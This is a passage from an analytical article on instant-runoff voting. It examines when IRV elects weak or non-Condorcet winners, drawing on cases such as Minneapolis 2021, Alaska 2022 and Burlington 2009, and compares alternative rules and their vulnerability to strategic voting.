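Missing rankings also leave many winners without a majority of everyone who voted. In 95 of the 182 elections, the winner's final total was less than half of the ballots cast in the first round. This happened in 57 of the 72 elections that limited rankings, but in only 38 of the other 110. In an extreme case in San Francisco, the winner finished with 24.3 percent of first-round ballots. Such a winner may be weak, or may be a lower choice of thousands of voters who had no rankings left. When voters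 could have ranked everyone but chose not to, possibly no candidate had majority support, in which case no voting rule could have elected one who did.

Missing second choices can hide a center squeeze too. When voters on one side leave a centrist unranked, as in the earlier example with a distance cutoff, a study of the ballots may wrongly record that IRV elected the Condorcet winner. A study may also wrongly record that IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner, since a voter who leaves out two candidates might have preferred the one who won.

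Finally, the ballots cover only the candidates who ran. A centrist may lose a party primary, or may decide not to run because they expect to be eliminated in the first round. If E had not run in the original center squeeze example, W would have beaten F 51 to 49, making W both the majority winner and the Condorcet winner. The election would count as a success for IRV, although 74 of the 100 voters would have preferred E to W.

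## Elections in which a weak candidate won or was said to have won

McCune and Wilson counted American and Australian ballots as voters had cast them and found only four elections in which IRV elected the weakest of the last three candidates by any measure. They were in Minneapolis, Moab, Hunters Hill and Lismore. IRV's two best-known failures, in Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in 2022, are not among them.

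### Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021

Five candidates ran for the Minneapolis Ward 2 city council seat in 2021, and voters could rank three of them. Robin Wonsley Worlobah, a democratic socialist, narrowly led on first choices with 2,763, followed by Yusra Arab of the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party with 2,719 and the Green incumbent, Cam Gordon, with 2,508 (City of Minneapolis, *2021 City Council Ward 2 election results*, 2021). The other two candidates, Tom Anderson and Guy Gaskin, were eliminated first. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune and McCune, 2021) gives the ballots that remained.

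| First choice | Arab second | Gordon second | Worlobah second | No second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | – | 908 | 756 | 1,572 | 3,236 |
| Gordon | 801 | – | 1,177 | 822 | 2,800 |
| Worlobah | 1,088 | 1,299 | – | 492 | 2,879 |

Gordon had the fewest first-place votes, 79 behind Worlobah, and was eliminated. Gordon's supporters ranked Worlobah second more often than they did Arab, so Worlobah won by 4,056 to 4,037. A recount reduced the margin from 19 votes to 13.

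| | Arab | Gordon | Worlobah |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plus second places | 5,125 | 5,007 | 4,812 |
| Pessimistic Borda | 8,361 | 7,807 | 7,691 |
| Average Borda | 9,018 | 8,839 | 8,888 |
| Optimistic Borda | 9,675 | 9,871 | 10,085 |

Worlobah is the Bucklin loser and the pessimistic-Borda loser, but has the highest optimistic Borda score. Gordon is last on average Borda, and Arab is last on optimistic Borda. The Borda results differ because Arab's supporters cast three times as many bullet votes as Worlobah's, which counts against Arab under optimistic scoring. Some voters may also have had preferences they could not record, since anyone who ranked Anderson, Gaskin and Arab had no space left for Gordon or Worlobah.

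When the missing rankings are filled in by McCune and Wilson's method, the weakest candidate depends on the measure. Worlobah becomes the Borda loser, with 8,894 points against 8,918 for Arab and 8,933 for Gordon, so Worlobah must be the one American Borda loser they found on completed ballots. But Arab replaces Worlobah as the Bucklin loser, with 5,682 first and second places against Worlobah's 6,015.

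The head-to-head results formed a cycle. Worlobah beat Arab by 19 votes, Arab beat Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635.

Even the rules that critics of IRV prefer pick different winners in this election. Todd and Volić report that three standard Condorcet rules, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze, would all have elected Worlobah. This is consistent with measuring a defeat by the number of votes for the opponent, since only 3,708 voters preferred Gordon to Worlobah, fewer than the winning side had in either of the other contests. If the rules measure a defeat by its margin instead, they elect Arab, who lost by only 19 votes. Todd and Volić's own rule also elects Arab, with Worlobah second.

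McCune and McCune show that if just 80 of the voters who ranked Arab first and Gordon second had reversed the two, Worlobah would have been eliminated and Arab would have beaten Gordon. Arab lost the ward as a whole, but would have won separate IRV counts in precincts 1 and 5 and in the rest of the ward.

A cycle doesn't always produce a weak winner. Mike Hutchinson won a 2022 Oakland school board race under IRV. According to Todd and Volić's figures, he beat Nick Resnick head to head by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. These margins put Hutchinson less than 3 points behind Resnick under average Borda and more than 380 ahead of Manigo. Fox and Bruyns find that four of their five versions of the Borda count elect Resnick and the fifth elects Hutchinson.

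### Moab, Utah, 2021

Moab's voters ranked five candidates for two city council seats. In Utah cities that use ranked ballots to fill several seats, officials run an ordinary IRV count for the first seat, then delete the winner from every ballot and run IRV again for the next seat. *A Comparison of Sequential Ranked-Choice Voting and Single Transferable Vote* traces this method to Payson and Vineyard in 2019.

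RCVis' *Moab City Council Recount* (2021), on a website that displays ranked-choice results, shows the count for the first seat.

| Candidate | First choices | Three candidates left | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Taylor | 700 | 818 | 911 |
| Josie Kovash | 462 | 485 | 852 |
| Luke Wojciechowski | 456 | 484 | – |
| Mike McCurdy | 181 | – | – |
| Anthony Charles | 23 | – | – |

McCune and Wilson classify Taylor as the Bucklin loser and the optimistic-Borda loser, and say that IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner. Of the last three candidates, only Wojciechowski could have been that winner, because Kovash lost to Taylor in the final round. Wojciechowski was eliminated by a single vote. The count before the recount, in RCVis' *Moab City Council* (2021), had the same one-vote gap, 483 to 484. In an earlier count on RCVis, with about 100 fewer ballots, Kovash was eliminated instead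 and Wojciechowski won the seat.

The transfers suggest that Wojciechowski stood between Kovash and Taylor, sharing many supporters with Kovash but being more acceptable than Kovash to Taylor's side. When Wojciechowski was eliminated, 367 ballots moved to Kovash and 93 to Taylor. When officials removed Taylor for the second count, Wojciechowski gained 138 first-place votes and Kovash only 47, while most of Taylor's other ballots went to McCurdy.

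However, the voters didn't all fit on one line with Wojciechowski in the middle. After Wojciechowski's transfers, Taylor had 911 first and second places, before counting second places from Kovash's supporters. Kovash had 852, before counting any from Taylor's supporters. For Taylor to come last under Bucklin on these figures, at least 60 of Taylor's supporters must have ranked Kovash ahead of Wojciechowski. None would have done so if the voters had all fit on that line.

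This election is a poor comparison with a mayoral race because it filled two seats. Wojciechowski easily won the second, beating McCurdy by 1,083 to 627 in RCVis's final round. If Wojciechowski had won the first seat, Taylor would very probably have won the second, because Taylor beat Kovash head to head and McCurdy had few first choices while Taylor was in the race. So IRV's failure to elect the Condorcet winner probably affected only the order in which the two won.

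Taylor was also a reasonable choice for a council with two seats. Under the single transferable vote, a candidate for one of two seats needs just over a third of the votes, or 608 in this election. Taylor had 700 first choices and would have won a seat in the first count.

Having two seats also changes who runs and how people vote. Kovash and Wojciechowski drew support from many of the same voters, but neither had much reason to withdraw when two seats were available. In a race for one seat, their supporters might have united behind one of them.

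Critics have still cited this election as evidence against IRV. The Utah Legislature's slides about the election, *Moab*, have the heading "Condorcet Failure". The label is accurate for the first seat, although the candidate it refers to joined the council anyway.

### Hunters Hill and Lismore, New South Wales

McCune and Wilson describe the two Australian cases but do not print the ballots. In the 2021 election for mayor of Hunters Hill, IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner, a result they call a center squeeze. In Lismore's 2015 election for the state legislative assembly, the IRV winner was also the Condorcet winner. Both IRV winners came last on optimistic Borda but not on any other measure.

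Switching from average to optimistic scoring adds half a point to a candidate's score for every bullet vote for somebody else. A winner could therefore fall behind a rival only by having more bullet votes than that rival, so each winner must have received more bullet votes than at least one rival.

In Hunters Hill, the Condorcet winner can't have been the average-Borda loser and the IRV winner wasn't, so it must have been the candidate who lost the final round. The same reasoning applies to Kovash in Moab. In both elections, the Condorcet winner was eliminated before the final round, which the average-Borda loser then lost.

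It is harder to call the Lismore result a failure. As shown earlier, even a majority winner can come last on optimistic Borda if enough of the winner's supporters cast bullet votes. An invented 100-voter election shows that this can also happen in a closer race with fewer bullet votes.

| First choice | A second | B second | C second | No second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 7 | 7 | 30 | 44 |
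| B | 4 | – | 15 | 10 | 29 |
| C | 4 | 14 | – | 9 | 27 |

IRV eliminates C, and A beats B by 48 to 43. A would also beat C by 48 to 42, so A is the Condorcet winner. A has the most first-place votes, the most first- and second-place votes combined, and the highest pessimistic and average Borda scores. But A comes last under optimistic Borda, with 115 points to B's 118 and C's 116.

Optimistic scoring would give each of A's 30 bullet voters 4 points to distribute, one more than a voter who ranks every candidate, even if they thought B and C were equally good second choices. The Lismore result is therefore better evidence that this way of scoring bullet votes is flawed than that the winner was weak.

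### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska held this special election to replace Don Young, a Republican congressman who had died in office. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Al Gross, an independent, had withdrawn. After Peltola won, Palin called the voting method "crazy", and Senator Tom Cotton called it "a scam to rig elections". Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, reject Cotton's charge but find several faults in the result. They give the ballots as follows.

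| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

IRV eliminated Begich, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026. But in one-on-one contests, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. He was therefore the Condorcet winner, but he lost in a center squeeze even though most supporters of each rival ranked him second.

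Peltola was not the weakest candidate on any of the measures that ranked ballots allow.

| | Begich | Palin | Peltola |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plus second places | 135,266 | 90,671 | 94,918 |
| Pessimistic Borda | 189,076 | 149,644 | 170,717 |
| Average Borda | 211,585.5 | 167,162.5 | 186,998 |
| Optimistic Borda | 234,095 | 184,681 | 203,279 |
| Last places on complete ballots | 8,297 | 62,874 | 61,102 |

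Peltola comes second on every line and Palin comes last. Unlike in Minneapolis, the treatment of bullet votes doesn't affect the order. Palin also lost both head-to-head contests, which makes her the Condorcet loser.

Peltola beat Palin comfortably on Borda but only narrowly on acceptability. If bullet voters had ranked the remaining candidates as other voters with the same favorite did, Palin would have had 88,609 last places and Peltola 87,496, a difference of 0.6 percent of the electorate. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding divisive winners could reasonably say that Peltola was nearly as bad a choice as Palin. But Peltola had far more first places than either rival, and plurality voting would have elected her too.

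The 34,049 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had the strongest grounds for complaint. Graham-Squire and McCune calculate that if 6,000 of them had stayed home, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola, their last choice. Begich would also have won if Palin hadn't run. This isn't evidence that IRV was unfair to Palin, because a majority of the voters with a preference favored each of her rivals over her.

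The same seat was up for election again three months later. In their later review of American elections, Graham-Squire and McCune describe the November contest as essentially a rerun, since the only new candidate received less than 2 percent of the vote. Palin again finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. This time Peltola was the Condorcet winner, probably because turnout was higher, and she beat Palin by a wider margin. Given that result, Peltola is unlikely to have been a weak candidate in August.

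### Burlington, Vermont, 2009

Burlington's mayoral election had five candidates. IRV eliminated Dan Smith, an independent, and James Simpson, a Green, leaving the Progressive mayor Bob Kiss, the Democrat Andy Montroll and the Republican Kurt Wright. McCune and McCune give these ballots.

| First choice | Kiss second | Montroll second | Wright second | No second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
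| Kiss | – | 2,043 | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |
| Wright | 495 | 1,513 | – | 1,289 | 3,297 |

Montroll was eliminated, and Kiss then beat Wright 4,314 to 4,064. Head to head, Montroll would have beaten Kiss 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright 4,597 to 3,668. As in Alaska, IRV eliminated a Condorcet winner who was the second choice of many voters on both sides.

| | Kiss | Montroll | Wright |
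|---|---|---|---|
| First plus second places | 4,809 | 6,110 | 4,435 |
| Pessimistic Borda | 7,791 | 8,664 | 7,732 |
| Average Borda | 8,663 | 9,592.5 | 8,243.5 |
| Optimistic Borda | 9,535 | 10,521 | 8,755 |
| Last places on complete ballots | 2,280 | 866 | 3,375 |

Kiss, like Peltola, comes second on every line. Wright comes last and loses to both other candidates head to head. But he had the most first-place votes, so plurality voting would have elected the weakest of the three. IRV prevented that but did not elect the strongest candidate. Todd and Volić's full rankings also put Kiss above Wright in Burlington and Peltola above Palin in Alaska.

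Kiss narrowly avoided last place on pessimistic Borda, beating Wright by only 59 points. Kiss led only because of voters who don't fit a left-right order with Montroll in the middle. Of these, 495 ranked Wright first and Kiss second, and 371 ranked Kiss first and Wright second. Without those second choices, Kiss would have been 65 points behind Wright. The other two Borda treatments give Kiss a much larger lead because Wright's supporters cast the most bullet votes.

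Bristow-Johnson (2023), in *The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose*, uses an almost identical set of ballots to argue that IRV elected "the wrong candidate". Bristow-Johnson reasons that each voter should count equally, so Kiss shouldn't win when more voters prefer Montroll to Kiss than the reverse. About 1,500 of Wright's supporters had ranked Montroll second. If 371 of them had ranked Montroll first, IRV would have eliminated Wright, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss. Campaigners for IRV had told voters they could safely rank their favorite first, which was false for these voters.

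This is a strong case for Montroll, but it doesn't imply that Kiss was the worst of the three. By Bristow-Johnson's own majority standard, Kiss was a better winner than Wright.

Burlington repealed IRV the following year, which McCune and McCune attribute to the controversy over this election. Bristow-Johnson wanted to keep ranked ballots and change how officials counted them. By 2021, former Vermont governor Howard Dean was campaigning for IRV's return.

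### When missing the best candidate means electing the worst

In every three-candidate race where IRV fails to elect a Condorcet winner, as in Alaska and Burlington, the IRV winner comes second in the head-to-head order. That candidate loses to the Condorcet winner but beats the other finalist, who loses to both. Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023) point this out in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*, where they defend Peltola's win on the ground of her core support.

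Such a winner can still be the Borda loser, as W was in the original center squeeze. Let *a* be the Condorcet winner's margin over the IRV winner, *b* the Condorcet winner's margin over the other finalist, and *f* the IRV winner's margin in the final round. On average Borda, a candidate's distance above or below the average score is half the sum of their head-to-head margins. That sum is *f* − *a* for the IRV winner and −*f* − *b* for the other finalist. The IRV winner is therefore the Borda loser only if

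*a* > *b* + 2*f*.

| Election | *a* | *b* + 2*f* |
|---|---|---|
| Original center squeeze, 100 voters | 48 | 6 |
| Alaska | 8,408 | 48,079 |
| Burlington | 590 | 1,429 |

The Condorcet winner has to beat the IRV winner by a much larger margin than they beat the other finalist. This is most likely when the IRV winner starts with few first-choice votes and depends on transfers, because almost all other voters then prefer the Condorcet winner. W began with 26 percent of first-choice votes. Kiss had 34 percent and Peltola had 40 percent, so the Condorcet winners beat Kiss and Peltola fairly narrowly.

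Failing to elect the best candidate is therefore different from electing the worst. In Alaska and Burlington, IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner, but it did not elect the weakest candidate either. In Alaska, IRV elected Peltola and a Condorcet rule would have elected Begich, but neither rule would have elected Palin. In Lismore, IRV elected the Condorcet winner, who was the weakest candidate by one measure.

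## What the gap means for choosing a voting rule

By several measures, IRV can elect a weak candidate. Critics who conclude that voters should prefer another rule also need to show that a good rule should not elect a candidate who is weak by a reasonable measure, which is harder to defend. They also need to show that some other rule does better.

### Why every rule sometimes elects a weak candidate

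In the original center squeeze, 49 voters rank the candidates F-E-W, 26 rank them W-E-F and 25 rank them E-W-F. Each candidate is the weakest by some measure, because E has the fewest first places, W has the lowest Borda score and F has the most last places. Every rule must elect one of the three, so no rule can satisfy the first premise on all these measures. But the measures don't deserve equal weight in this case, because E has only one fewer first place than W, beats both rivals head to head, has the highest Borda score and is nobody's last choice.

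A critic could instead pick one measure and ask for a rule that never elects the weakest candidate by that measure. Such rules exist, but they can elect candidates who are weak by the other measures. For example, Bucklin voting never elects the Bucklin loser when ballots are complete, but it elects X here.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | X | B |
| 15 | A | B | X |
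| 30 | B | X | A |
| 15 | B | A | X |
| 6 | X | A | B |
| 4 | X | B | A |

X is ranked first or second on 70 ballots, compared with 66 for A and 64 for B. But X has the fewest first places (10), has the lowest Borda score (80, compared with 111 for A and 109 for B), and loses to each rival by 60 to 40. IRV eliminates X in the first round and elects A.

Choosing a voting rule means comparing how often each rule elects weak candidates, how weak those candidates are, and what voters would give up to avoid them. Defenders of instant-runoff voting say voters would give up a principle about whose preferences should count and the guarantee that ranking a second choice cannot hurt their first choice.

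### Core support

Hyman and colleagues, two of whom were at FairVote, argue that IRV follows its own version of majority rule. A Condorcet rule compares two candidates using every ballot that ranks one above the other, while Hyman and colleagues' core support criterion leaves some of those ballots out.

The criterion starts from a rule's full ranking of the candidates and compares each candidate X with each lower-ranked candidate Y. Hyman and colleagues call the candidates ranked below Y the minor candidates relative to Y, and all the others, including X and Y, the major ones. Each comparison ignores the minor candidates and counts only the ballots on which X or Y is the highest-ranked major candidate. The rule meets the criterion if the higher-ranked candidate wins every comparison.

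In Alaska's August 2022 election, IRV ranked Peltola first, Palin second and Begich third.

| Comparison | Ballots left out | Core support | All ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola–Palin | None | 91,266–86,026 | 91,266–86,026 |
| Peltola–Begich | Palin first | 75,799–53,810 | 79,451–87,859 |
| Palin–Begich | Peltola first | 58,973–53,810 | 63,618–101,217 |

Begich wins both of his contests when all ballots count and loses both when only core support counts.

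IRV is the only rule that meets the criterion. No candidate is minor relative to the one ranked last, so every comparison with that candidate depends only on first-place votes. The last-ranked candidate must lose all these comparisons, and so must have the fewest first-place votes. IRV eliminates this candidate first. The remaining comparisons leave that candidate out, so the same reasoning applies to each later elimination.

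Hyman and colleagues defend leaving some voters' second choices uncounted by appealing to freedom of association, which includes the freedom not to associate. Many parties let only their own members vote in a primary. Similarly, they argue, a society may think that Democratic voters should not influence the choice between two Republicans, Palin and Begich, and that Trump's supporters should not influence his opponents' choice between Peltola and Begich. IRV does count the second choices of Begich's voters, whom Hyman and colleagues see as more willing to support another candidate. About 79 percent of Begich's voters ranked a second choice, compared with 69 percent of Peltola's and 64 percent of Palin's.

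The main objection is that IRV's own ranking determines who counts as major. Hyman and colleagues themselves say that IRV and the criterion are equivalent, so the proof that only IRV meets it restates how IRV works and gives no independent reason to use it. The same procedure would produce plurality voting if every candidate counted as major, and a Condorcet rule if only the two candidates being compared did. Anyone defending IRV on the basis of freedom of association would have to explain why the order of elimination is the right way to decide which candidates are major.

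The center squeeze suggests that it can't. IRV eliminates E, who is one vote behind W, so F's 49 supporters have no say between E and W. If two of F's supporters put E first, IRV eliminates W instead, and W's supporters help choose between E and F. The voters' parties and alliances are the same in both cases.

The Alaska argument also groups voters by party in one comparison and by their opinion of Trump in another. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that such arguments depend on information that ballots don't contain. Besides, a general election, unlike a party primary, chooses someone to represent everybody, which is a good reason to count everybody's preferences.

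It is still reasonable to want a winner with committed supporters, and that is a fair argument for Peltola, who had 40 percent of first-place votes. It is a weak argument for W, who had only one more first-place vote than E.

### Later-no-harm

A voting rule satisfies later-no-harm if adding lower-ranked candidates to a ballot can never hurt the candidates ranked above them. IRV satisfies it because it counts a voter's second choice only after the first is eliminated. For the same reason, IRV can fail to elect a compromise candidate such as E, whom F's supporters ranked second.

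No Condorcet rule can satisfy later-no-harm. Nine voters are enough to prove it.

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | A-B-C |
| 1 | B-C-A |
| 1 | C-A-B |
| 2 | A only |
| 2 | B only |
| 2 | C only |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 4 to 3. Suppose the rule elects A, and the two voters who ranked only A then add C as their second choice. C still beats A by 4 to 3 and now beats B by 5 to 4, so C is the Condorcet winner and the rule must elect C. These two voters made A lose by adding a second choice. The ballots are symmetrical, so the same can happen if the rule initially elects B or C.

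Under IRV, ranking a second choice can't hurt a voter's favorite. This property, later-no-harm, removes one reason to cast a bullet vote, although many voters cast bullet votes anyway. But ranking a favorite first can still cause the voter's second choice to lose. Voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second in Alaska, or Wright first and Montroll second in Burlington, helped eliminate their second choice and got their last choice.

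Under IRV, a candidate can also lose by gaining support, which many people would assume is impossible. Fox and Bruyns point out that if 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had ranked Peltola first instead, IRV would have eliminated Palin, and Begich would have beaten Peltola. They worry less about deliberate manipulation than about ordinary campaigning, since a candidate could win those extra votes with a good debate and lose the election as a result. Hyman and colleagues accept this as a consequence of core support, because a candidate's supporters have no say over the other candidates while their own survives elimination. Under the Borda count and Bucklin voting, a winner can never lose by gaining support.

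### The case for Condorcet rules

Foley and Maskin (2025) give an example in which 45 percent of voters rank Red-Purple-Blue, 25 percent rank Purple-Red-Blue and 30 percent rank Blue-Purple-Red. Head-to-head, Purple beats Red 55 to 45 and Blue 70 to 30. IRV eliminates Purple and elects Red.

Foley and Maskin give three reasons to prefer Purple. A majority prefers Purple to Red, Purple is a compromise between two opposing sides, and Blue shouldn't affect the choice between Red and Purple. To support the third reason, they suppose that Blue's supporters move Blue from first place to last, making their ranking Purple-Red-Blue. Purple then has 55 percent of first-place votes, and any sensible rule would elect Purple. Since nobody has changed their mind about Red and Purple, they conclude that Purple should win the original election too.

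This is mainly an argument for electing the best candidate, because Red isn't the weakest. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, Purple has a Borda score of 125, Red has 115 and Blue has 60. But a Condorcet rule would also nearly eliminate wins by Borda losers. If voters rank every candidate, the rule could elect a Borda loser only when there is no Condorcet winner, which is rare in public elections.

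McCune and Wilson reply that Condorcet rules can elect the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, which IRV never does. In a three-candidate race, if IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner, that candidate has the fewest first-place votes. They doubt that voters would often accept a winner "with the fewest votes".

Foley and Maskin's example of the 2022 Senate race in Ohio shows how large the gap might be. They guess that if the retiring senator, Rob Portman, had run as an independent, he would have had 16 percent of first choices, against 46 percent for the Republican JD Vance and 38 percent for the Democrat Tim Ryan. But they also estimate that he would have beaten Vance by 54 to 46 and Ryan by 60 to 40 in one-on-one races. Portman's low share of first choices would partly reflect his position between two party nominees, so it wouldn't show that voters disliked him. Still, many people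 would find it strange if he won with so few first choices, and a voting rule needs public acceptance.

Foley and Maskin propose a different ballot to deal with this. An open primary would choose three finalists, and voters would then mark whom they preferred in each of the three possible pairs. They would not mark a first choice, and the results would be three head-to-head counts. With four finalists, voters would have to compare six pairs.

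### Changing which candidate goes out

A city could keep IRV's rounds and change only how officials choose which candidate to eliminate. Bottom-two runoff eliminates the head-to-head loser between the two candidates with the fewest first-place votes. The Coombs rule eliminates the candidate with the most last-place votes, and the Baldwin rule eliminates the one with the lowest Borda score.

| Rule | 19 voters: first out | 19 voters: winner | Center squeeze: first out | Center squeeze: winner |
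|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | C | A | E | W |
| Bottom-two runoff | A | B | W | E |
| Baldwin | A | B | W | E |
| Coombs | A | B | F | E |

All three alternatives avoid the weak winner in both examples. Bottom-two runoff always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, because it eliminates only candidates who have just lost a head-to-head contest. The Baldwin rule does too when ballots are complete, because a Condorcet winner then never has the lowest Borda score. Coombs is guaranteed to elect the Condorcet winner only when preferences are single-peaked.

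When three candidates form a cycle, bottom-two runoff elects whoever has the most first places. One of the bottom two beats the other, and in a cycle that candidate must then lose to the leader. In Minneapolis Ward 2, where the last three candidates formed a cycle, bottom-two runoff would have elected Arab instead of Worlobah.

Bottom-two runoff can elect the Borda loser, the candidate with the lowest Borda score, when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 18 voters rank A-B-C, 18 rank A-C-B, 33 rank B-C-A, 15 rank C-A-B and 16 rank C-B-A. A wins under both bottom-two runoff and IRV, even though A's Borda score is 87, compared with 100 for B and 113 for C. The Baldwin rule always eliminates the Borda loser first, so A would lose. Its drawback is that officials have to compute Borda scores and decide how to treat unranked candidates.

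### What the alternatives cost

The alternatives give voters a reason to misreport their second choices. Suppose 45 voters rank A-B-C, 15 rank B-A-C, 15 rank B-C-A and 25 rank C-B-A. Every rule in the next table elects B if everyone votes sincerely. A's supporters could try to change this by "burying" B, which means ranking B last even though B is their second choice.

| Rule | How many of A's 45 supporters must bury B for A to win |
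|---|---|
| Borda count | 26 to 39 |
| Bottom-two runoff | 26 or more |
| Baldwin | 33 or more |
| Coombs | 41 or more |
| Bucklin | Burying can't work |
| IRV | Burying can't work |

Burying can backfire under the Borda count. If more than 40 of A's supporters do it, the winner is C, their real last choice.

IRV is vulnerable to a different strategy. If between six and nine of A's supporters rank C first, IRV eliminates B, and A beats C. If fewer than five do so, B still wins, and if 11 to 14 do so, C wins. This strategy comes less naturally than pushing a strong rival down the ballot. Grofman and Feld cite John Chamberlin and colleagues, who argue that such schemes take sophistication because a campaign has to tell its own supporters to vote for somebody else.

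**The Borda count.** Foley and Maskin show how burying could have worked in Alaska if officials had used average Borda scores. Rounding the ballots to percentages, they estimate that 25.5 percent of voters ranked Peltola first, Begich second and Palin third. The table shows the scores, in points per 100 voters, if some of these Peltola voters swap Begich and Palin. The last row extends their calculation by one percentage point.

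| Share of all voters who swap | Begich | Palin | Peltola |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 111.5 | 88 | 100.5 |
| 12% | 99.5 | 100 | 100.5 |
| 13% | 98.5 | 101 | 100.5 |

With the trick, Peltola wins at 12 percent, but Palin wins at 13 percent. These voters like Palin least, and she lost to both rivals head to head on the actual ballots.

A candidate with a majority of first-place votes can also lose under the Borda count. In a 2022 race for the Alaska House, Sarah Vance received 4,960 of 9,519 first-place votes, or 52 percent. According to Fox and Bruyns' figures, average Borda would have elected Louis Flora by 92.5 points. Vance would have won if 186 of the 735 voters who ranked her first and Flora second had ranked only her.

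Fox and Bruyns looked for such weaknesses in their American ballots and compared the results with Graham-Squire and McCune's earlier study of IRV.

| Share of elections in which | IRV | Average Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Voters could elect their favorite by ranking fewer candidates | 0.5% at most | 22.3% |
| Voters could get a better result by moving a compromise candidate to first | 3.8% | 13.8% |
| Removing losing candidates would change the winner | 1.6% | 4.3% |
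| Gaining support could make the winner lose | 1.6% | 0 |

The IRV figures exclude elections with a first-round majority, so they overstate IRV's rates relative to Borda's. The top two lines show only that voters could have changed the result by voting differently, and Fox and Bruyns think organizing enough of them would be hard. They prefer the Borda count's weaknesses to IRV's. One version of the Borda count gives a voter's first choice fewer points if the voter ranks fewer candidates. This removes the incentive to cast a short ballot, but it also gives less weight to people who have an opinion about only one candidate.

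Under **Bucklin voting**, a voter's second choice can help defeat their first, even when everyone votes sincerely. In an earlier example, the Condorcet winner, A, had only 54 first- and second-place votes, against 73 for each rival. If A's 48 first-place supporters had named no second choice, each rival would have had 49 and A would have won. Voters who understand this will stop ranking second choices, as many did in Alabama's primaries, making Bucklin much like plurality.

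The Coombs rule depends on whom each voter likes least, which a ballot naming only one candidate doesn't show. Officials would have to require complete rankings or make an assumption about the missing ones. Grofman and Feld report tests by Chamberlin and colleagues on five American Psychological Association elections, with missing rankings filled in two ways for each election. Coombs elected the Condorcet winner in all ten cases, IRV in eight and plurality in five. But strategic voters could have changed the IRV result in only one of the ten. Under Coombs, the smallest group that could change the result averaged about 420 voters.

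Grofman and Feld conclude that Coombs is better than IRV at electing Condorcet winners and probably worse at discouraging strategic voting, but they don't say which matters more.

**Condorcet rules.** Under bottom-two runoff, Peltola could have won in Alaska if 18,800 of the 47,407 voters who ranked Peltola first and Begich second had put Palin second instead. Begich would then have lost narrowly to Palin and been eliminated, as he was under IRV. Foley and Maskin recommend a Condorcet rule designed to prevent this. If there is no Condorcet winner, it eliminates the candidate who comes first in the fewest different rankings, counting only rankings that at least 4 percent of voters chose. This tends to protect centrists, because their supporters disagree about which side to rank second. The rule also defeats every attempt to bury B in the 100-voter example. However, it is harder to explain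 than IRV, and the protection depends on preferences being close to single-peaked.

### Why IRV ballots are an imperfect guide

Most real-ballot comparisons of these rules use ballots cast under IRV. Those voters had no reason to bury a second choice, because IRV would not have rewarded them for it. Some might have done so under the Borda count or bottom-two runoff. The results may therefore make IRV's competitors look better than they would be in practice.

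Candidates' decisions about whether to run create a bias in the other direction. Foley and Maskin argue that studies of ranked ballots miss races in which centrists stayed out because they expected to lose. Their examples are Portman in 2022 and Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema in 2024. If a Condorcet rule had persuaded such candidates to run, it might have elected different winners from IRV more often than the ballots suggest. Nobody can measure either bias without real elections under another rule, and Foley and Maskin urge states to try one.

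### Frequency, severity and the realistic alternative

If IRV and a Condorcet rule elect different candidates in one election out of a hundred, switching to the Condorcet rule is worthwhile only if the benefit in that one election outweighs any extra confusion or strategic voting in all hundred. The two rules appear to differ about that often in American elections where no candidate has a first-round majority. Weak winners are rarer still, so avoiding them adds only a little to the case for switching.

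How much voters lose in these rare cases also matters. Electing a Borda loser who trails two similar rivals by a few points does little harm, while electing a candidate most voters strongly oppose could do a great deal. Reformers may reasonably accept some disadvantages to avoid a rare but serious mistake in electing a governor, but not in filling a local office with little power.

Polarization makes IRV more likely to elect a weak candidate and makes that outcome more harmful. In simulations with complete ballots, IRV elected Borda losers most often when voters formed equal and opposed camps. In such an electorate, the winner's views may be far from those of half the voters, and a compromise candidate may be available. A closely divided state therefore has more reason to consider a Condorcet rule than a city where most voters broadly agree. But voters in such a state also have the most to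 gain from strategic voting, and many may refuse to rank a centrist. In simulations with bullet votes, the Condorcet rule lost most of its advantage in avoiding the minimum-utility candidate.

The realistic alternative to IRV is usually plurality. According to Percival, the repeal that Alaskans rejected in 2026 would have restored party primaries and general elections in which voters choose one candidate. Plurality can elect a Condorcet loser, and McCune and Wilson say it does so much more often than any commonly studied ranked rule. In some polarized simulations, plurality elects Borda losers less often than IRV, but it elects minimum-utility candidates far more often. In Burlington, plurality would have elected Wright, the weakest of the three main candidates. IRV's weak winners are therefore a poor reason to return to plurality, whatever they imply about Condorcet rules.

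The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy takes a similar position. It found that IRV and Condorcet rules outperformed plurality, two-round runoffs, Bucklin voting and several versions of the Borda count, and it considers both mostly resistant to harmful strategic voting. It slightly favors IRV over Condorcet rules for practical reasons. That is a sensible default for a typical election, but it gives less guidance for a polarized three-way race, where the two are most likely to elect different candidates.

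### The law in the United States in 2026

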